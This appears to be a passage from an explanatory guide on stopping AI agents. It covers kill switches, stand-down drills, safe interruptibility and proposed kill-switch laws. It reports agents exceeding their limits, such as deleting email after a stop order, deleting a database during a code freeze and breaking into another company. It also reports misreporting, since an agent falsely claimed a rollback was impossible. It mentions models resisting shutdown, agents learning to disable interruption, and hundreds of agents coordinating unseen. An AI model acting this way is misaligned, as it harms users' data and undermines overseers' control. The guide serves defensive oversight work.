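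The harness can find out what a script will do by running it on a copy first. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a system that runs a command in a sandbox and reports its effects. In one case, the user asked for a database update, and the command also deleted three tables. The command looked like what the user had requested, but the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The system blocked the command, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the part that the task needed. The reports had a median length of 0.9 kilobytes, short enough to include in a prompt. An automatic reviewer read them, so the tests don't show how much the reports would help a person. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes to files were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, but this is only a correlation.

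The prompt also shows what can't be undone and offers alternatives. Salerno and colleagues recommend making reversibility clearer and letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach, which is the purpose of option D. Without it, an agent that can't delete a file with one command may propose another. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, so a prompt about permanent deletion shouldn't offer "don't ask again".

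The last line covers the case where nobody answers. If the action is irreversible, the agent should treat no answer as a refusal, because going ahead after ten minutes without a reply only delays the damage. Meanwhile, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as writing the third draft while the second is still in the folder.

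## Stopping a run and confirming that it has stopped

An approval gate can only block an action before it happens. If something harmful gets past it, someone has to stop the agent while it is working. They can send the model a message telling it to stop, or use a *kill switch*, which ends the agent's activity without relying on the agent to follow instructions.

A message telling an agent to stop only adds text to the model's prompt. It works if the harness delivers it before the next action and the model then outputs no more commands. Pressing Ctrl+C in AutoGPT was a kill switch because it ended the program regardless of what the model would have output next. Lovell notes in an article for the AI Accelerator Institute that, in tests, some models have acted against attempts to shut them down.

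### The agent that went on deleting email

Meta researcher Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. Her screenshots show her giving the order by instant message, according to Krebs on Security (2026). In a post on 23 February 2026, she wrote "I couldn't stop it from my phone" and described running to her Mac mini to stop it there (reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

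In the post she also summarised her instruction as "confirm before acting". According to TechBriefly (2026), the original instruction asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and ended "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on the small practice inbox before she gave it the real one.

Yue believes the larger volume of email triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Compaction shortens an overfull history, usually by summarising it. If the summary left out her instruction, the next prompt would have contained the task of tidying the inbox but no reason to wait. This would explain why the small inbox caused no trouble, but it remains unconfirmed. Confirming it would require a log of the prompt before and after compaction,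 not just screenshots of messages.

Compaction also doesn't explain why her later messages didn't stop the agent. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its current work, or one command may already have been deleting many emails. The model may also have received the messages and output another deletion anyway. The published accounts don't show which of these happened, but a kill switch would have worked in all three cases.

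The agent later apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again. Such a promise has no effect on the next run unless the harness saves it and adds it to later prompts, and even then it is only another instruction.

A fixed stop command that the harness recognises itself, without passing it to the model, is better than a message. The command should work from wherever the user is likely to be, because someone whose agent is on a rented server can't run to the computer as Yue could.

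### The stopping procedure

Ending one program is enough only if all of the agent's work depends on it. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out, powerful AI systems run across several computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Even a small agent may have scripts, helper agents and requests under way in different places. A full stop therefore takes eight steps:

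1. Halt new actions. The harness refuses every further command from the model and holds those already in its queue. Without this step, the agent can start new processes while someone is still looking for the old ones.
2. End the agent's process and everything it started. Ending a program often leaves the programs it launched running, so background scripts like Ash's would carry on. If the agent has its own virtual machine, shutting that down ends everything inside it.
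3. Cancel scheduled jobs. Otherwise a job like the one Flux set up can start the work again an hour later, or when the machine restarts. Cloud services have schedulers too, and shutting down the agent's machine doesn't affect those.
4. Revoke credentials. A copied access token works from any computer, so a helper agent running elsewhere can keep using it. Open login sessions need ending as well, because some of them survive a change of password.
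5. Cut network access. This blocks a process that nobody found, or one using a credential that nobody knew it had. The agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file, which its owner might not have thought to revoke.
6. Preserve the logs. Someone copies the prompts, commands and results to a place where the agent can't write. If they skip this, the repair may erase the only record of what went wrong.
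7. Check for remaining activity. The evidence is in the systems the agent acted on, such as the mail server or the cloud account. Without this check, a stop that only closed the agent's window looks the same as one that worked.
8. Restore the data. This comes last because a deletion script that is still running would delete the restored copy too. Until it is done, people may unknowingly work with damaged data.

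The order can change in an emergency. If an agent is deleting data at another company, an operator might revoke its credential first, because that may take one click, while finding all its processes may take ten minutes. Neither revoking the credential nor cutting the network cancels a request that the other company has already accepted.

People are also slow compared with software. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test of agents. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. That was quick for an institution, but the script that deleted Craig's files took only 103 seconds. It makes sense to have one command carry out the first four steps, and to let either a person or software trigger it.

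Three US agencies gave similar advice in October 2026, in voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the main points. The operator should shut down affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, revoke the credentials the agent accessed and remove anything that could restart it. The guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs with timestamps. (Laws that would make a kill switch compulsory are the subject of "Judging proposals to require a kill switch by law".)

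Revoking access is much easier if each agent has its own account. When an agent works through its user's account, revoking access also locks out the user, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them did what. Security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving each agent a separate identity, with permissions only for its task. An executive of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, also wants the credentials to be short-lived. If a credential lasts 15 minutes, the agent loses access within that time even if revocation fails.

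The same article criticises the agencies' guidance for omitting accounts and access tokens from the layers to monitor. Mitiga has an interest here because it sells security services, but the point is sound. Logs from the systems that receive an agent's requests provide evidence of whether it has stopped that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. Those logs also have to be kept long enough. The article cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia, which went undetected for 72 days, so a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted before the tip was discovered.

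How long to keep checking depends on what the agent may have scheduled. If a job could run once a day, ten minutes without activity is little evidence that the run has stopped, and the check has to last more than a day unless someone can inspect every scheduler.

The guidance advises rebuilding the agent's software from verified copies and testing that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before the agent starts again. It also suggests replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

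### What an abrupt stop can break

Stopping an agent can also do damage. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old table to a new one in the same database, and someone stops it after 6,200. Software that reads either table will find customers missing, and the record in progress may be in both tables.

Locked files can cause a similar problem. A program that edits a shared file often creates a lock, a marker that keeps other programs from changing the file at the same time. If the harness ends the program before the program removes its lock, the file may stay locked. The next agent that tries to edit the file may then keep retrying until it reaches its step limit.

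Transactions and checkpoints reduce the damage from stopping a run partway through. A *transaction* groups changes so that the database makes either all of them or none. If the agent moves records in transactions of 500, a stop at record 6,200 undoes the last 200 and leaves the first 6,000 moved. A *checkpoint* is a saved point from which work can resume. In this example, it would record that twelve transactions are complete, so the next run can begin at record 6,001.

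A *snapshot* is a copy of the whole database at one moment. Restoring it can undo the migration even if the agent moved all 10,000 records wrongly, but it also removes every order customers have placed since the snapshot was taken.

In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends that the agent call a fixed script for critical jobs like this one instead of improvising commands. The script can save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact steps to reverse the change.

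The harness can also allow a grace period of a few seconds for the current batch to finish before it ends the process by force. That suits a migration, but during a mistaken deletion, a script as fast as the one that deleted Craig's files could remove thousands more. The grace period should therefore depend on the tool, and be zero for any tool that deletes.

When people rely on an agent, for example to route deliveries or answer customers, stopping it interrupts that service. Staff may hesitate to stop it unless they have another way to do the work.

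### The Replit recovery, and what rollback can't reach

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs. It did so during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. When he asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database.

The agent's answer about the rollback was false. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but a Replit spokesman also credited the product's checkpoints, according to IT Brew. He said the agent had hallucinated (produced false information) and that the company now has it search Replit's documentation before answering such questions.

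The Stack quotes a passage from that documentation that already stated, correctly, that a rollback covers database changes. Someone who loses data should therefore check the manual or ask the provider before accepting an agent's claim that the data is gone. Testing a restore before the agent gets access to anything valuable is better still.

According to the same passage, a rollback discards all changes made after the checkpoint, including the user's own, along with the context of the conversation with the AI. A user who rolls back first may therefore lose the record of why the agent deleted the database, so preserving the logs comes before restoring data.

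Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is probably the most valuable because it prevents the agent's mistakes from reaching live data.

A rollback restores only the systems it covers. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells a "rewind" feature for agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside the company's own systems are harder to undo. A rollback also can't unsend an email that someone has read or make a leaked customer list private again. The user can ask for a refund, send a correction or change a password, but these are new actions, and some need another party's consent.

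Rolling back data can make an agent's outside actions more harmful. Suppose an agent pays a supplier at 14:05, and someone then restores the accounts database to its 14:00 state. The money has left the bank, but the record of the payment is gone, so the restarted agent may pay the supplier again. The harness should keep its list of outside actions separate from the data it restores, and compare the two before the agent resumes.

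### Whether interruption teaches an agent to avoid it

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it try actions and giving it a numerical reward for the results. If interruptions reduce the reward, the program may learn to avoid them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem.

In the paper's example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the walk to the door, working outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot learns to stay inside, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside. A more capable robot might learn to disable the shutdown button.

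The remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour and not as part of the task. After a history h, the agent takes action a with probability

θ·I(h)·π_stop(a|h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a|h).

Here π is the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions), and π_stop is the behaviour the interruption imposes, such as standing still. I(h) ranges from 0, when the situation doesn't call for an interruption, to 1, when it does. The factor θ limits how likely the interruption is to take effect. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, as θ rises towards 1, π still becomes as good as the best policy for a task without interruptions.

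Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value Q of each action in each situation. After an action earns reward r and leads to situation s′, they move their estimate towards these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where a′ ranges over all the actions available next
- Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a_next), where a_next is the action the agent actually takes next

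Suppose a person shuts down an agent whenever it is outside in the rain. Q-learning updates its estimate of the value of going outside using the best next action, so the forced shutdown doesn't lower that estimate. Sarsa uses the action that happened, which in the rain is the shutdown, so its estimate falls. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given enough exploration, and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, after an interruption, it updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

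The proofs don't guarantee that every stop works. The agent has to explore, so θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, must start below 1, and some interruptions have no effect during learning. For an idealised agent that can learn any computable deterministic environment, the proof uses θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), where t is the number of steps. After a million steps, θ is still about 0.93.

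Much of this may not carry over to language models. Developers commonly train them with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Orseau and Armstrong wrote that it was unclear whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, classes policy-gradient methods and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though they can sometimes be modified to be so. In one of its environments, an agent can step on a button that disables its interruption, and a safely interruptible agent would have no reason to do this.

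In ordinary use, however, stopping a run doesn't change the model's parameters, so pressing stop doesn't teach the agent to resist being stopped. The risk arises if a developer later trains the model on interrupted runs and gives those runs a low reward. For this case, the US guidance advises that recovery from an incident in training should not reinforce the behaviour that caused it.

A model that has learned nothing from earlier shutdowns might still obstruct one because it would leave a goal in the prompt unfinished. Safe interruptibility doesn't rule this out, so the kill switch should run as a separate program that the agent has no permission to change.

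### Running a stand-down drill

A *stand-down drill*, as described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, tests whether an agent that has been ordered to stop is still acting or can still reach any system. The article says agents must be tested as a team. Tests of one agent at a time can miss what agents do together. In OpenAI's July incident, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

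In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for network operators. An agent makes several harmless, simulated changes while a supplier notification and an account update wait in a queue. Halfway through, the tester withdraws the agent's permission, then independently checks what happened to the queue, the credentials and any tasks the agent had delegated.

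A version for a small team could use a planning agent, two helpers, a background script and one queued update. Every action writes a numbered line to a test server that the agents can't otherwise change. The team passes if it meets all of these criteria:

| Check | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Was the team busy? | The server received lines from both helpers and the script just before the order |
| Have the effects ended? | No new lines after the agreed time, for longer than the longest scheduled interval |
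| Is anything left? | No running processes, helper agents, queued actions or scheduled jobs |
| Do the credentials still work? | The server refuses each of them when the tester tries it |
| Are the logs complete? | The harness's log contains every action on the server's list |
| Can the data be restored? | The restored test data match the snapshot |

The first check matters because an idle team would pass most of the others without proving anything.

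The most informative single measure is the number of actions completed between the order and the last effect. If source i acts r_i times per second and continues for d_i seconds after the order, and q queued actions still go through, the number is

N = Σ r_i·d_i + q.

Suppose the planning agent stops at once and the server's log shows the following for the rest:

| Source | Actions per second | Seconds until it stops | Actions after the order |
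|---|---|---|---|
| First helper | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Second helper | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Background script | 20 | 12 | 240 |
| Queued account update | – | 60 | 1 |
| Total | | | 248 |

Someone watching only the agents would count seven late actions and might be satisfied. The script is clearly the first thing to fix, because ending it after four seconds would reduce the total to 88, while stopping both helpers instantly would reduce it only to 241.

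The total treats all actions alike, so the tester should count irreversible ones separately and accept none. If the queued update had been a payment, it would have mattered more than the script's 240 lines. The measure also starts when someone gives the order to stop, so it leaves out the time taken to notice the problem. Participants in a US government workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

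The tester should then repeat the drill with the planning agent unreachable, so that it can't pass the stop order on. The helpers still have to stop. In another round, the tester should stop a single helper and watch whether the planning agent starts a replacement. Starting one would be sensible after a crash, but after a stop order it restarts work that somebody wanted to end.

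## Judging proposals to require a kill switch by law

A company that has never run a stand-down drill may discover in an emergency that its stop order doesn't work. No US federal law requires it to test the order beforehand. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of both houses of Congress proposed requiring kill switches for advanced AI. The European Union adopted a different kind of requirement for stopping AI systems in 2024, but has postponed the date when companies must start complying.

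### The House bill

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- It runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
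- It offers the system to others, for instance through a programming interface.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Because the first condition includes products, a code editor built on another company's model could also be covered if it earned enough.

The company would have to be able to stop inference (running the model to produce output), cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have 15 days to report any "covered incident" it became aware of. There are four kinds:

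- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control

Only unintended behaviour has to cause a minimum amount of harm to count, so a system that changed its own safety restrictions without permission could count even if nobody suffered a loss.

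After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would then verify that it had. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

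Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest company covered would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so one day of defiance could cost it two weeks of that revenue.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, because after that it would have to be reintroduced.

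### The Senate bill and the EU's stop button

In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. By his summary, anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, as News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports.

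Paul feared that an open-ended requirement would extend to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch to analyse prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this as further delay. He called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. The Senate has not voted on the bill's merits.

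Whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies depends on what a system is for, so it can apply to a small company and not to a large one. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, grade exams, assess credit or serve as safety components in products such as lifts. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

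The last phrase matters for a job like a database migration, where stopping the program halfway could leave the records split between two tables. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

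These duties were to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for safety components. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

### Two cases

Suppose an agent on one person's computer spends the night creating, analysing and deleting drafts of a report, using a commercial model. Suppose also that another agent, on a rented server, starts sending wrong invoices to a company's customers. It has two helper agents, a scheduled job at a cloud provider, and access tokens for the company's email and accounts. The duties would affect the two cases very differently:

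| Duty | File loop on one computer | Agent spread over many services | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be able to stop the model for everyone (House bill) | Could end the loop, but also every other customer's work | Could end the agents' next steps, but not the scheduled job | Companies above the cost and revenue thresholds |
| Be able to suspend one account or pattern of use (House bill) | Could end the loop if the company noticed it | Could stop this customer's agents from using the model | The same companies |
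| Report an incident and obey an emergency order (House bill) | Would not apply | Would apply only if the case met one of the four definitions | The same companies |
| Build in a stop that ends in a safe state (Article 14) | Would not apply, because writing this report isn't high-risk | Would apply only if the agent's work were high-risk, such as assessing credit | Suppliers of any size |
| Assign a trained person to oversee the system (EU AI Act) | Would not apply | Could shorten the time before somebody noticed, if the work were high-risk | Organisations using high-risk systems |

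These proposals add little for the person with the file loop. That person can already close the program, but nobody is awake to do it. At Xiao's estimate of about $830 a night, the loop would have to run for about 120,000 nights to cause $100 million of damage. A step limit would have ended it within the hour, but neither the House bill nor Article 14 specifically requires one.

A company that can cut off the invoice agent's model can do part of the first step of a full stop, which is to halt new actions. Someone still has to find the scheduled job, revoke the tokens and deal with requests that other services have already accepted. Kennedy's switch, as he described it, would also leave those tasks undone. A developer can't always cut off its model, either. Ash and Flux, for example, ran on an open model, and its developer can't stop copies on other people's machines.

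It is doubtful whether the House bill would have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that covered incidents exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that covered systems are those a company offers to others. The attack began inside OpenAI's own test, with a model it had not released. A lawyer could argue that breaking into another company is not red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and this argument doesn't address the fact that the model was unreleased.

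The House bill's emergency power also comes late, because the Secretary can issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Anadolu Agency instead describes orders against systems that pose a risk of catastrophe. The Frontier Act, a separate bill introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

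### Arguments over a compulsory switch

The case for requiring a kill switch by law starts from the principle that nobody should sell a powerful system they can't turn off. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the House bill as a commonsense safeguard for human control, MacKenzie reports in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. Ray Wang of Constellation Research, an analyst firm, told IT Brew that people should be able to turn such a system off, but added that this isn't easy.

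Neither US bill would create a universal kill switch. Each would give a company control over its own systems, which is possible for models it hosts itself. Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke Security sells tools for monitoring agents, is right that a universal switch is nearly impossible today. He compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide. His objection still applies in part to the bills, because an agent can carry on with a different model.

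Rebholz would rather have each organisation control its own agents and keep other people's out. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, also quoted by IT Brew, likes the idea of sending agents' requests through a gateway, where software can check for sudden jumps in the number of calls or unusually large data transfers. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to this idea because it would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for guidance on finding agents, verifying who built them and monitoring their actions.

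Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that a government could use such a law quickly enough. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of a "false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the law requires. His point about speed is hard to dispute for damage as fast as the loss of Craig's files, but weaker for an incident that lasts for days. His second warning is a prediction, and without a law companies could do even less than it would require.

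Lieu disputes the argument that the government already has the powers it needs, citing the export control order that the Commerce Department issued on 12 June 2026, which led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. He argues that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that gave them no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. This is a good reason to settle the procedure before an emergency, but his bill only partly does so. It would require an emergency order to be proportionate, yet the Secretary would only have to consider requiring companies to build in milder measures, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities.

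Milder measures matter because a shutdown also stops useful work. The case of Paul's doctor shows how far the effects could spread. A small company's prescription tool would fall below the House bill's thresholds, so the company wouldn't have to build a kill switch. But if the tool ran on a large company's model, it would fail when that model went offline. The bill would have the Secretary weigh the risk to critical infrastructure and consider requiring a move to a backup system or an earlier version. A backup helps only if someone has tested that the tool works with it.

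Critics also ask who should decide to stop an agent. IT Brew frames this as a choice between the software's vendor and the customer's head of IT. Kennedy would leave the decision to the company that makes the model. The House bill would let Homeland Security overrule that company, and the EU gives a stop button to the people overseeing a particular system. The victim of an attack may notice it first, as Hugging Face might in a similar case, but neither US proposal would give the victim a right to have the agent stopped. A hotline for victims to reach the model's developer would be a modest addition to either bill.

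Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who used to lead work on machine learning ethics at X, makes the most useful objection. She argues that talk of a big off switch lets the industry avoid a deeper problem, which is that companies give agents access and tools the work doesn't require. Zee News quotes her as also wanting independent testing and effective shutdown capabilities, so she isn't arguing against switches themselves.

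The PocketOS incident supports her view. No kill switch could have saved the company's database, but a token limited to managing web addresses would have. Limited access helps even when nobody notices a problem, while a kill switch requires someone to notice. According to Zee News, OpenAI's developers discovered what their agents had done to Hugging Face only after several days. Limited access doesn't replace a switch, however, because an agent can also misuse access that its task requires. Summer Yue's agent, for example, needed access to her inbox to tidy it.

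### Steering the agent instead of stopping it

The harness can block a single action and offer a permitted one instead of ending the agent's run. The security company Check Point calls this *steering* and argues that a kill switch should be the last resort, according to the Finnish trade publication ETN. Check Point would still stop an agent immediately and automatically if an attacker had taken control of it. It claims that agents pursuing their task too single-mindedly are a far more common problem and usually need correction.

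The software compares each planned action with the original task. It allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to suggest a safe way to continue. Check Point also warns that people will bypass security software if it interrupts their work too readily. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but developers who turn off approval prompts already do much the same.

Suppose the agent in the invented run proposes to delete its first draft. A kill switch would end the run there. A steering harness would block the deletion and prompt the model to edit the draft or move it to an archive folder. The agent could then keep working, and the user would still have the draft.

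This works only if the software detects the danger beforehand. The script that deleted Craig's files looked like the routine removal of an old copy, so a check that didn't follow its links to the live files would have let it through. Claude Code's auto mode, which steers agents in a similar way, also missed some of the real cases in Anthropic's test.

Steering can also leave a loop running. If the agent archives each draft instead of deleting it, it can go on writing, analysing and archiving until it reaches a limit. The loop becomes harder to detect, because the archive keeps growing and the work folder never returns to an earlier state.
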